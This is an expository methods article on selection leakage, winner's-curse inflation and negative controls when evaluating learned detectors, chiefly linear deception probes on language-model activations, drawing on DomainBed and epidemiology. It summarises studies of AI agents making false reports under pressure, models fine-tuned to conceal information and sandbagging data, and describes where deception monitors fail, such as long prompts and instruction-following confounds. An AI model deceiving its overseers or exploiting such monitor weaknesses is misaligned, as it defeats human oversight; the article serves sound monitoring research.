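# Leakage audits and negative controls for testing learned detectors under distribution shift

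## Learned detectors and their scores on unfamiliar data

A learned detector is a trained model that scores how likely each input is to have some property. One detector might score videos for signs of forgery, another a chatbot's answers for signs of deception. Developers usually test a detector on a kind of data not used in its training, because it will be applied to such data in use. The test result can be too high if, between training and publication, a person or a script chose one version of the detector from many in a way that depended on the test data. A leakage audit is a set of checks for this fault. Researchers in deepfake detection, biomedical prediction and the study of language models have worked on parts of the problem, but they share little vocabulary.

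### How a linear probe turns activations into a score

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that developers train on the internal activations of a larger model. A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. Much of a probe's appeal is that it adds very little to the cost of running the model, which computes these vectors anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work behind the probes that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. They estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

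Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, give a clear example of the training, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 layers. They took 306 true statements and put each one in the model's mouth twice: once after an instruction that it is an honest assistant, once after an instruction that it is a deceptive one. They cut the last five words off every statement, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. Then they recorded the activations at one layer, over the words of the statement only, because the instruction itself gives the label away. Averaging over those words turns each response into a single vector *x*, and logistic regression looks for a weight vector *w* such that the score

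*s* = *w* · *x*

comes out high for the deceptive versions and low for the honest ones. A penalty on large weights, called regularization, restrains the fit. What comes out is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a response lies.

### Ranking well and catching lies

Such scores are usually summarized by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random positive example, one that has the property, scores above a random negative one. For example, if a probe gives three deceptive responses the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest responses 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive response at 0.9 outranks all four honest ones, the one at 0.6 outranks three, and the one at 0.4 outranks two, so nine of the twelve pairs are in the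 right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is a perfect ranking, and anything below 0.5 means that positives tend to score below negatives. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, doubling every score doesn't change it, and it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales.

Using a monitor requires choosing a threshold, the score above which an alarm goes off. The threshold determines the share of positives that the monitor catches and the share of negatives that set off a false alarm. In the small ranking above, a threshold of 0.8 catches one of the three lies with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but sets off false alarms on half of the honest responses. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases because it depends only on the ranking.

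A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put AI agents under pressure in simulated everyday applications and compared the agents' reports with their actions. They replayed the recorded runs, or trajectories, through a smaller open-weight model and trained a probe on its layer 27 to recognise outright false claims. On 37 trajectories with such claims and 295 without, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. At thresholds set for 1%, 2% and 5% false alarms, it caught 7, 21 (56.8%) and all 37 of the positive trajectories. These figures are rough, because each positive trajectory changes the detection rate by almost three percentage points, but an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms would have a much weaker monitor than the AUROC suggests.

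Zhang and colleagues count catches by whole trajectory but false alarms by single neutral turn, so the 2% false-alarm rate is not the share of honest runs that would set off an alarm. If the AUROC compares whole trajectories, it can be used to estimate an upper limit for that share. Every honest run above the threshold scores higher than all 16 missed trajectories, and each of those pairs is wrongly ordered. Only 2.1% of all pairs are wrongly ordered, so at most about 5% of honest runs could set off an alarm.

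### Why the unfamiliar domain counts

A domain is a body of data with a common source or setting, and the test domain is the one left out of the detector's training. Scores inside the training domain are often close to perfect and not very informative. Bajwa and Poesio trained a logistic-regression probe with averaged tokens on truncated statements, and it scored 1.000 on held-out statements from the same set. The probe scored 0.706 on role-play scenarios, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and caught 7.8% of the lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. It scored 0.974 on another outside set, which was built like the training data in that only the instruction separates an honest case from a deceptive one. Out-of-domain data can be more or less unfamiliar, so a single out-of-domain score measures performance at only one degree of unfamiliarity.

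Probes can score poorly on unfamiliar data partly because a probe with a few thousand weights and about 490 training responses can usually separate the two classes in many different ways, some of which have nothing to do with lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that between 29% and 41% of the responses labeled "deceptive" from Google's Gemma 3 models might not have been lies, because the model had answered correctly despite an instruction to lie. The probes scored those responses just as high as the real lies. They may have detected an intention to deceive or the presence of a deceptive instruction, and in-domain accuracy isn't enough to determine which. Across domains, the probes' scores ranged from 0.874 down to 0.147.

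A detector's threshold can transfer to unfamiliar data less well than its ranking of examples. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested an established type of deception probe on models they had fine-tuned to hide something. The probe's AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.91 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.75 on these models, which is still usable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through, also depends on the threshold, which they had set on unrelated everyday answers. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where chance is 0.5.

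Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem with prompt length. Their simplest linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones. An operator who trusts an inflated score may use a cheap probe in place of a more expensive monitor or a human reviewer. The lies or attacks that the probe misses then go unnoticed, and the reported score gives the operator no reason to look for them.

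### Thirty-two probes and the choices between them

Suppose a researcher trains one probe on each layer of a 32-layer language model to detect role-play deception, then tests the probes on 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses from another domain. The 32 probes are the candidate pool, the set of detectors to choose from. The selector is whatever picks one of them. It can be a fixed rule, such as "take the layer with the best score on held-out role-play data", or a researcher who looks over the scores and chooses by judgment. The harness is the code and procedure that splits the data, trains the probes, selects one, and scores and reports the results. The AUROC on the test domain is the fraction of the 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response in which the deceptive response ranks higher, so moving a single deceptive response from the bottom of the ranking to the top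 adds 0.01.

This is close to what people do in practice. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play deception in the same Llama model and tested it on three other deception sets, where it scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. (The match with the earlier 0.706 is a coincidence.) Probes trained directly on the test sets, using only 100 directions taken from the role-play activations, scored between 0.869 and 0.950. So those 100 directions contained the information needed to detect deception in the other sets, but the role-play probe had learned a direction that did not carry over.

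Yoo and Skapars used only the fifteenth layer because earlier work by other researchers had found the highest cross-domain AUROC there. Their study therefore still involves layer selection, even though it was done in another paper. Selection leakage is any dependence of the chosen candidate on the test-domain labels, and whether it occurred here depends on which data the earlier work used.

The most visible choice is which layer to use, and the training data often don't show which is best. Bajwa and Poesio compared all 32 layers by cross-validation, which means training on part of the training data, scoring on the rest, and rotating the parts. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. Their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest score, which was layer 12. For one of the Gemma models, Kumar's 95% confidence interval for the best layer ran from layer 1 to layer 32 of 34.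 When ten layers score almost equally well on the training data, researchers who can see the test-domain scores may use them to choose.

Besides the layer, researchers must choose the regularization strength, the method for pooling tokens into one score, the random seed, the threshold and the direction of the score. Kumar used cross-validation to choose among four regularization strengths, while Bajwa and Poesio copied the value from an earlier deception probe. Pooling can greatly affect the result. Bajwa and Poesio's logistic-regression probe scored 0.706 on role-play when it averaged over all the tokens of a response and 0.554 when it used only the last one.

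The seed is the number that fixes the random parts of a run. Regularized logistic regression has a single best solution, so the seed affects it mainly through how the data are split. For probes with hidden layers, the random starting point matters too. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data, which they deliberately drew from a different distribution than the test data. This lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed. Switching from the simple linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by 0.039.

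Changing a detector's threshold affects its catch rate but not its AUROC. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published threshold code of a well-known deception probe from the research group Apollo Research. After they corrected it, the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The running example is especially weak here because it has only 100 honest responses, so a 1% false-alarm rate depends on a single response.

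The direction of a detector's score is a choice that is easy to overlook. A probe trained to give deception high scores may give it low scores on another domain. Reversing the sign changes an AUROC of *A* to 1 − *A*, so Kumar's worst transfer result, 0.147, would become 0.853. A researcher who fixed the direction in advance would have to report the 0.147 as a failure. Flipping the sign after seeing the result makes the detector look good only by using the test labels to choose the direction.

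Combining the 32 candidates with four regularization strengths, three pooling methods and three seeds gives 1,152 candidates, or 2,304 if the sign can also be chosen. A published score usually belongs to one of them. Using the test data to choose that candidate can inflate its score, by an amount that depends partly on the number of candidates.

### Two kinds of control

Laboratory scientists use controls to check that an experiment detects an effect when there is one and detects nothing when there is none. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing biofilm, a protective coating that can make them harder to kill. As a positive control, the researchers treat some samples with an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely. As a negative control, they leave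 other samples untreated and expect no inhibition. If biofilm grows under the antibiotic, or fails to grow in the untreated samples, the results for the new compounds are not very reliable. Hunter and colleagues add that scientists use both terms loosely. For example, some call a group on standard treatment a negative control, although standard treatment may well have an effect.

Epidemiologists often cannot assign exposures to people and have to work with records, where sick and healthy people differ in many ways at once. In *Negative Controls*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) proposed using negative controls, a laboratory technique, to detect the resulting bias in observational studies. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper, still uses their definition. The analyst picks two variables that have no causal link but are subject to the same bias as the pair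 under study. An association between them then points to bias. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a handbook chapter on health-data research, treats both positive and negative controls as research questions with known answers.

*Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2022) used both positive and negative controls. As a positive control, the researchers checked that their method reproduced the known higher risk of fatigue after infection in unvaccinated people. Their negative controls included the risk of an ingrown toenail, which nobody expects the virus to cause, though people who see doctors more often might well have more of them on record. They also compared people vaccinated against flu on odd-numbered days with people vaccinated on even-numbered days, with more than half a million in each group, and expected no difference.

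Positive and negative controls can also test a harness. The effect of interest is then a fault, namely a selector's use of the test labels. A positive control for a leakage audit is a run with a known fault, such as a selector deliberately given access to those labels, which the audit must detect. A negative control is a run in which the effect is absent by construction, so any effect found is an artefact of the harness.

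## What counts as choosing on the test domain

In this section, a choice leaks if changing only the test-domain labels could have changed it. This counterfactual definition applies to a researcher's judgment as well as to a script, and an audit for selection leakage needs to cover both.

In symbols, let *D* be all the data outside the test domain, *X* the test inputs, *Y* their labels and *r* any random numbers involved. A selector *S* uses some or all of these and returns one candidate. It leaks if there are two ways of labelling the same test inputs, *Y* and *Y*′, for which

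*S*(*D*, *X*, *Y*, *r*) ≠ *S*(*D*, *X*, *Y*′, *r*).

Suppose someone swaps the labels on half of the 200 test responses from another domain. Choosing the layer whose role-play probe scores best on held-out role-play data would still give the same layer, but a researcher who chose the layer with the highest of the 32 probes' test scores would now probably get a different one. The second method leaks test information even if it selects the same layer as the first when the labels are correct. So if a suspect method selects the same layer as a leak-free one on a single dataset, that is only weak evidence that it didn't use the test labels.

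Whether a choice leaks under this definition does not depend on how much harm it does. A researcher who would abandon layer 12 only if its test AUROC fell below 0.5 has used the test labels, even though the published score would usually be the same without them.

### Other ways for test data to get in

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, defines information leakage more broadly, as any case where information meant only for deployment becomes accessible during development. This includes several things the relabelling definition leaves out.

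Training on test rows is a fault in the candidates themselves, because it makes their weights depend on the test labels. A harness can have this fault even if its selector uses no test data. A milder case involves the scaler, which shifts and rescales each activation dimension to mean zero and unit variance before training. If researchers compute the means and variances on training and test data together, the test inputs affect the probe but the test labels do not, so there is no selection leakage. Yoo and Skapars avoided even this influence from the test inputs by computing the statistics on their role-play data and applying them unchanged to the three test sets.

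Some methods openly use unlabelled test inputs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies such set-ups by the data available to the developer. In domain generalization, the developer has labelled data from the training domains and nothing from the test domain. In domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled test inputs. Adapting a detector this way is legitimate as long as nobody ranks it against detectors developed without those inputs. The base model may also have been pretrained on the test data, and choosing a layer without using test data does not fix that.

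The narrower definition is useful because an auditor can apply it by changing the labels and rerunning the selector. However, an evaluation can be free of selection leakage under this definition and still be unfair in one of these other ways.

### Choosing without the test labels

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote their paper because researchers in domain generalization often chose settings by untested heuristics or did not report how they chose them. Readers could not rule out that the settings had been chosen using the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets, to compare three such rules.

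The PACS dataset has the same object classes in photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. If sketches are the test domain, a researcher using training-domain validation sets aside part of the photos, paintings and cartoons, trains every candidate on the rest, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data. The rule assumes that test examples resemble training examples.

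Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the shift to a new domain. If the training domains are photos, paintings and cartoons, the researcher trains three models for each setting, leaving out a different domain each time, and scores each model on the domain left out. The researcher then picks the setting with the best average score and uses it to train a final model on all three domains. This method assumes that the training and test domains are drawn from a common population of domains.

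Leave-one-domain-out validation is easy to confuse with the benchmark practice of rotating the test domain and averaging the results. *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, an example given by Mucsányi and colleagues, compared ways of dropping features during training on PACS and chose the variant with the best average accuracy over the four left-out domains (82.91%, against 79.94% for the baseline). Sketches were one of the four, so the sketch labels helped to choose the method whose sketch accuracy the paper then reported. To keep test labels out of the choice, the rotation has to stay inside the training domains.

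Training-domain validation and leave-one-domain-out validation don't use the test domain, but both can fail badly when a misleading cue holds in all the training domains. *WOODS*, a set of time-series benchmarks (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), includes a dataset of artificial signals built to show this. The high-frequency part of a signal gives the right label 75% of the time in every domain. The low-frequency part gives it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains but 10% of the time in the test domain. Training-domain validation would score a model that relies on low frequencies at about 85% and one that relies on high frequencies at about 75%, so it would choose the low-frequency model. Leave-one-domain-out would also choose the low-frequency model, which gets 80% on one left-out domain and 90% on the other. That model would get 10% in the test domain, and a model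 that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues trained in the ordinary way got 9.8%.

A separate, shifted validation domain is a compromise between these rules and looking at the test domain. The researcher chooses using labelled data that differ from the training data in a way the test data might. In the signal example, any validation domain where low frequencies give the right label less than 75% of the time would lead to the better candidate. The choice is still legitimate because it uses no test labels, but its quality depends on a guess about the shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise say that the validity of a proposal to tune on an entirely separate dataset depends on how closely the datasets are related.

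Domains can also be parts of the same collection. In one of the WOODS datasets, they are successive frames of the same videos, and the misleading cue matches the label 90%, then 80%, then 10% of the time. A selector may then use the labels of early frames but not late ones. Anyone applying the definition must therefore first specify exactly which labels count as test labels.

### Oracle selection

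The third rule in DomainBed, oracle selection, chooses the candidate that does best on labelled data from the test domain, so it leaks by definition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark, but they report results for it under restrictions. Each algorithm got 20 queries, one for each of 20 random settings. Every run trained for a fixed number of steps, so nobody could pick the checkpoint where the test-domain score peaked. They selected on one fifth of the test domain and computed the final accuracy on the other four fifths, so luck on the examples used for selection did not carry over into the final score.

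Ordinary training on the pooled domains averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with the oracle. Most of the differences come from very few datasets. Compared with training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out lost 17.8 points on Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colours are a misleading cue, and at most 2.4 points on any other dataset. The oracle gained 6.5 points on Colored MNIST, 5.5 on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, and almost nothing elsewhere. An algorithm designed to ignore misleading cues scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation and 70.2% under the oracle. It would have looked like a major advance if its oracle score had been compared with a score another algorithm got without using the test domain.

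The argument against oracle selection is that someone who deploys a detector on a new domain has no labels from that domain to select with. Mucsányi and colleagues hold that once information about the test domain is available, the task is no longer domain generalization and needs its own benchmark. They also call the benchmarking of domain generalization contradictory, since every evaluation uses the target domain. Under the relabelling definition, evaluating on the target domain causes a leak only when a score influences a later choice.

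An oracle score is useful because it shows whether the candidate pool contains anything better than what the honest rule found. If it does, better selection could help. If it doesn't, the candidates have to improve. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this use for unfinished algorithms, provided that researchers label the results as oracle results and limit access to the test domain. Yoo and Skapars used target data to guide a search for useful directions and labelled the result an upper bound. Reporting an oracle score does no harm when researchers report the honest score beside it.

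Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that limiting the number of queries can make an oracle result pessimistic, so it may not be an upper bound. If one setting in 50 works well on the test domain, 20 random settings include at least one good one with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.33, so the oracle has no good candidate to choose in about two searches out of three. A selector that uses only training-domain data can try thousands of settings, and if the good settings also do well on that data, it may find one that the oracle never tested. With the 1,152 candidates of the running example, 20 queries would cover less than 2% of the pool. On Office-Home, another DomainBed dataset, the oracle averaged 67.1%, against 67.5% for training-domain validation, although the difference is within measurement error.

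### A layer taken from another paper

Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how truth probes transfer between kinds of statement. Under the definition, the question is whether Yoo and Skapars would still have used layer 15 if the labels of the insider-trading and sandbagging sets had been different from the start.

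Ying and colleagues tuned their probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to maximize average cross-domain AUROC between their own sets of true and false statements, which cover definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They first scored every fifth layer, then compared types of probe and ways of pooling tokens at the five best layers, and then compared six regularization strengths. For the smaller models, they kept the same type of probe and pooling and retuned only the layer, using the same criterion.

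If that average covers only the true and false statements, the labels of the deception sets did not influence the number 15, and Yoo and Skapars's choice involves no leakage. But Ying and colleagues evaluated probes on insider trading and sandbagging in the same paper. If the average for the 8-billion-parameter model included those sets, their labels influenced the choice indirectly, even though Yoo and Skapars never looked at a test score before making it. A citation therefore cannot establish whether there was leakage unless it comes with a list of the datasets used to make the earlier choice.

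The same paper also shows that one choice of settings can leak test information into some results but not others. Ying and colleagues picked the settings that maximized transfer scores between their own statement sets, then reported those same scores. Their scores on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its answer to agree with the user, do not have this problem as long as the sycophancy data was not used for tuning.

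### Overriding an honest rule

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had language models play characters who deny plain facts, such as a flat-earther, and checked whether existing probes still flagged the falsehoods. They chose each probe's layer on validation data held out from its training set. For two probes from Apollo Research, this rule would have picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer model, although earlier work had found that middle layers work best. They decided to give these probes an advantage and took the layers with the best score on a separate role-play dataset, which were layers 22 and 36.

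One of the two probes is built from instructions to be honest or dishonest. The other, the self-description probe, is built from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered both yes and no. Von Klinski and colleagues published the results for both early and later layers. Each number below is the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones.

| Test | Instruction probe, layer 4 | Instruction probe, layer 22 | Self-description probe, layer 5 | Self-description probe, layer 36 |
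|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer under the prompt that produced it | 0.645 | 0.862 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| Both answers under the character's prompt | 0.472 | 0.438 | 0.474 | 0.655 |
| False answer is the more likely one | 0.493 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.643 |
| False answer fits the character's belief | 0.551 | 0.747 | 0.292 | 0.000 |
| False answer obeys a formatting instruction | 0.520 | 0.170 | 0.505 | 0.956 |

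The choice of layers 22 and 36 used labels from the role-play dataset, a shifted validation domain that is fairly close to the tests because the model plays a character in both. Relabelling the tests would not have changed that choice. The decision to override the validation rule is harder to judge. It is honest if the researchers made it because the layers were suspiciously early, as they say, but it would leak if near-chance test scores had prompted it, even though the replacement layers came from other data.

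Both sets of results are public, so readers can see how much the override changes them. It raised the instruction probe's score on two of the five tests and the self-description probe's on three, so it helped less than intended. The instruction probe fails at either layer when both answers appear under the character's prompt, but it reaches its respectable 0.862 on the first test only at layer 22.

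### Choosing the direction after seeing the results

Choosing the sign after seeing the test score raises the average result even of a useless detector, one whose scores are unrelated to the labels. On *m* positive and *n* negative examples, its AUROC *A* varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)),

which is 0.041 for 100 examples of each class. A researcher who picks the sign afterwards reports the larger of *A* and 1 − *A*, which equals 0.5 + |*A* − 0.5|. If *A* is roughly normally distributed, its average distance from 0.5 is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. That is 0.033 here, so the useless detector averages about 0.53 and never falls below 0.5. On a test set the size of Yoo and Skapars's smallest, with 38 honest and 84 deceptive responses, it would average about 0.545.

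The gain is much larger when a detector is reliably wrong. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on a dataset in which the model is told to play a dishonest person, so true statements go against what the user expects. The probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, and flipping its sign would raise that to about 0.72.

The right sign can also differ from one test to the next, as the self-description probe at layer 36 shows. The Apollo researchers had already set its direction opposite to the intuitive one, based on empirical results. Whether that choice leaked test information into their own scores depends on which data those results came from, but it cannot have been based on the later stress tests. Across the five tests in the table, the probe averages 0.490 with the sign Apollo chose and 0.510 with it reversed, so it is worthless as a general lie detector. Someone who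 picked the better sign separately for each test would report an average of 0.812.

Flipping a score can also hide evidence that a probe failed. On the formatting test, every earlier probe except the self-description probe scored below 0.4, and most scored below 0.2. von Klinski and colleagues interpreted these low scores as a sign that the probes were tracking obedience to instructions instead of truth. Reversing the sign would turn the lowest score, 0.032, into 0.968, which would look excellent. To correct a sign without using the test domain, a developer can set it on training data or a validation domain and then keep it for every test.

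### Looking at examples and reading leaderboards

Mucsányi and colleagues count it as leakage, "just in a less automated way", when a researcher chooses settings after visually inspecting the test domain. The relabelling definition can miss this leakage. If the researcher reads test transcripts with the labels hidden, swapping those labels cannot change anything they do, but they can often work out the labels for themselves. For example, someone who reads how a simulated trader conceals an insider tip knows that it is a lie. If they then choose to average over all tokens because the lies in the test domain are spread through long answers, the choice depends on which responses are lies and should count as selection leakage. If they notice only that the test prompts are long, they have used only the inputs, as in domain adaptation.

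Leaderboard organizers compute scores from the test labels, so a researcher who adopts a setting because it ranks well has used those labels to choose it. Mucsányi and colleagues propose publishing only the ranking. This reveals less than the scores do, but a researcher who submits 32 probes can still use the ranking to find the best one. Another proposal, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention, is to add random noise to each score before releasing it. The noise hides small differences between candidates, so the choice depends less on the labels. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using a test set about once per paper. They consider repeated use within one study much more severe than the slow overfitting of a whole field to its benchmarks, which happens as researchers build on the published methods that scored best.

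### Leaving out a test domain

A researcher can also keep the detector fixed and choose among the test domains. Yoo and Skapars's baseline probe averaged 0.729 over its three targets. Without the sandbagging set, its weakest, the average would be 0.790. Dropping that set for its low score would strictly be selective reporting, not selection leakage, because the detector does not change. But the choice would depend on the test labels in the same way, and it would mislead readers about the probe's performance on unfamiliar data just as much. Researchers can prevent this by naming the test domains before computing any score.

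Yoo and Skapars did not do this. They report all three targets in the body of the paper. In the abstract, they report how much of the gap to the target-guided search their method closed, but only for two targets. The third is the easiest, and the baseline was already so good there that there was little gap to close. They also removed responses that a language model had labelled ambiguous, including 218 of 473 in one of the insider-trading sets. The removal applied to every candidate and did not depend on any probe's score, so it favoured none of them, but the results cover only the clear cases.

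### A layer chosen on training data alone

Bajwa and Poesio's choice of deception layer passes the relabelling test. They chose layer 12 by cross-validating on only the training statements, so swapping every label in their outside test sets would not change that choice. The same procedure led them to layer 19 for sycophancy and layer 20 for high-stakes situations.

Even when a study chooses its layer without using the test domain, its other choices may still depend on that domain. The regularization strength that Bajwa and Poesio copied from Apollo's probe raises the same question as layer 15, because the role-play test set also comes from Apollo. They trained five probes at layer 12 and published the scores of all five. The best score on one outside set, 0.992, came from a probe that uses the difference between the class averages, while the best on role-play, 0.706, came from a logistic-regression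 probe. A reader who quotes 0.992 and 0.706 as the method's performance has used test scores to pick a different probe for each set.

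## How much a peeking selector can add

Reporting the best of many test scores usually overstates performance, even if no candidate is better than the others. We can use the 32 layer probes of the running example to work out by how much.

### The best of 32 equally good probes

Suppose all 32 probes have a true AUROC of 0.70 on the test domain, the score each would get on an unlimited supply of responses. On 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, their measured scores scatter around 0.70. The highest will nearly always be above 0.70, and a researcher who peeks at the test scores publishes that one.

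The size of the scatter is the standard error of a single score, σ. A standard formula by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil estimates it for *n* examples of each class and a true AUROC of *A*:

σ² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *Q*<sub>2</sub> − 2*A*²)] / *n*²

Here *Q*<sub>1</sub> = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the probability that two random deceptive responses both outscore a random honest one, and *Q*<sub>2</sub> = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the probability that a random deceptive response outscores two random honest ones. With *A* = 0.70, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.538 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 0.576. With *n* = 100, σ is then about 0.0368.

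The gain also depends on the number of candidates. Let *m*<sub>k</sub> be the average value of the largest of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.07 for 32. If the probes' errors were independent and roughly normal, the best of 32 would score about 0.076 too high on average (0.0368 × 2.07).

The errors are not independent, because all 32 probes face the same 200 responses. If those responses happen to be easy, every score goes up. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two probes. The error of probe *i* is then

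σ(√ρ · *C* + √(1 − ρ) · *E*<sub>i</sub>),

where *C* is luck that all the probes share, *E*<sub>i</sub> is luck that belongs to probe *i* alone, and both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared luck averages zero and has no influence on which probe wins. Only the private luck helps the winner, so the expected gain is

σ · *m*<sub>k</sub> · √(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.9, the gain is 0.024 for the 32 probes. The table gives the gain for other pools, including the 1,152 combinations of layer, regularization, pooling and seed.

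| Candidates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 32 | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| 1,152 | 0.121 | 0.085 | 0.038 |

Going from 32 candidates to 1,152 raises the gain by less than 60%, so a researcher who looks at a few dozen test scores already gets most of what 1,152 would add by chance. More test data reduces the gain, but slowly. With 400 examples per class, σ and the gain are half as large.

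The formula also reproduces the gain of about 0.033 from choosing a useless detector's direction after seeing the result. The detector and its reversed copy are a pool of two with ρ = −1, because one gains exactly what the other loses, so the formula gives 0.041 × 0.56 × √2 ≈ 0.033.

A researcher can estimate the correlation from the test set by drawing 200 responses with replacement, rescoring all 32 probes, and repeating this about a thousand times. A single ρ is a simplification, because neighbouring layers will probably have more similar errors than distant ones. The researcher can avoid using ρ by subtracting each probe's original score from its new score in every resample and recording the largest difference. The average of these largest differences estimates the gain from luck in a pool of equally good probes, whatever the pattern of correlations.

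### Luck and fit

Real candidates differ in quality. If layer 20 really detects the test domain's lies better than layer 12, a peeking selector tends to choose layer 20, and the advantage persists on new responses from the same domain. The published score then includes both this domain-fitted gain, which comes from matching the detector to the domain, and the winner's curse, which is luck on the sample used for the choice and disappears on fresh data.

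Suppose the true AUROCs of the 32 probes are normally distributed around 0.70 with standard deviation τ, and let *s* = σ√(1 − ρ) be the standard deviation of the error that each measured score doesn't share with the others. The winner's measured lead over the average probe is then *m*<sub>k</sub>√(τ² + *s*²) on average. A fraction τ²/(τ² + *s*²) of that lead comes from a higher true AUROC, and the rest is luck.

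With τ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.9, the winner scores about 0.767. It would average 0.758 on fresh responses from the same domain, so the winner's curse is 0.009, compared with 0.024 in a pool of equally good probes. The simple formula therefore gives an upper bound on the luck in this model, but not on the total gain, which is 0.067 here. If the errors were independent, the gain would be 0.098, of which 0.039 would be real.

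The domain-fitted gain persists on fresh data, but like any oracle result, it depends on labels a deployer would not have. A selector without those labels gets some of the gain only if the layers that do well on held-out role-play data also tend to do well on the test domain.

Choosing a layer this way may not help on a third domain either. If the probes' true scores in the test domain and the third domain have a correlation of 0.3 and the same spread, the winner's real lead shrinks from 0.058 to about 0.017. With no correlation, the winner is no better on the third domain than a layer picked at random. Choosing the layer on one half of the test data and reporting its score on the other half removes the winner's curse, but not the gain from fitting the choice to the test domain.

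### Peeking on 2,047 tabular datasets

The largest study of these effects, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), used 2,047 tabular datasets with binary labels and did not involve domain shift. The median dataset has about 1,900 rows and 18 features. On each dataset, Roth ran a clean procedure and a copy with one planted fault, using the same five folds for both, and recorded the difference in AUROC.

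For the peeking experiment he built a pool of 19 configurations: nine random forests (which average many decision trees), five logistic regressions and five single decision trees. The leaky procedure drew *k* of them at random and kept the one with the best test score. The clean procedure picked one configuration at random. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his results.

| *k* | Leaky minus clean | Datasets with a gain | Gain over *k* = 1 | Gain over *k* = 1, divided by *m*<sub>k</sub> |
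|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% | – | – |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% | 0.043 | 0.037 |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 15 | +0.043 | 92% | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% | 0.065 | 0.035 |

In the first row, *k* is 1, so both procedures use one randomly picked configuration and the difference should be zero. The row is in effect a negative control, and it failed, because the difference is −0.021, about 25 standard errors below zero. The two procedures must therefore differ in something besides peeking. Roth attributes the result either to chance or to the leaky side being a single noisy test score while the clean side is a steadier cross-validation average. But noise is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so it should average out over 2,047 datasets.

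If that something lowers the leaky score by the same 0.021 at every *k*, the real effect of peeking is larger than Roth reports, about 0.061 at *k* = 10. The last column gives some support for this, because gains measured from the first row grow almost exactly in proportion to *m*<sub>k</sub>, as the theory predicts for the best of *k* draws, while the unadjusted differences don't. Roth had set aside half of the datasets for confirmation, and the effect at *k* = 10 was almost the same in both halves, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a flaw in the design would affect both halves equally.

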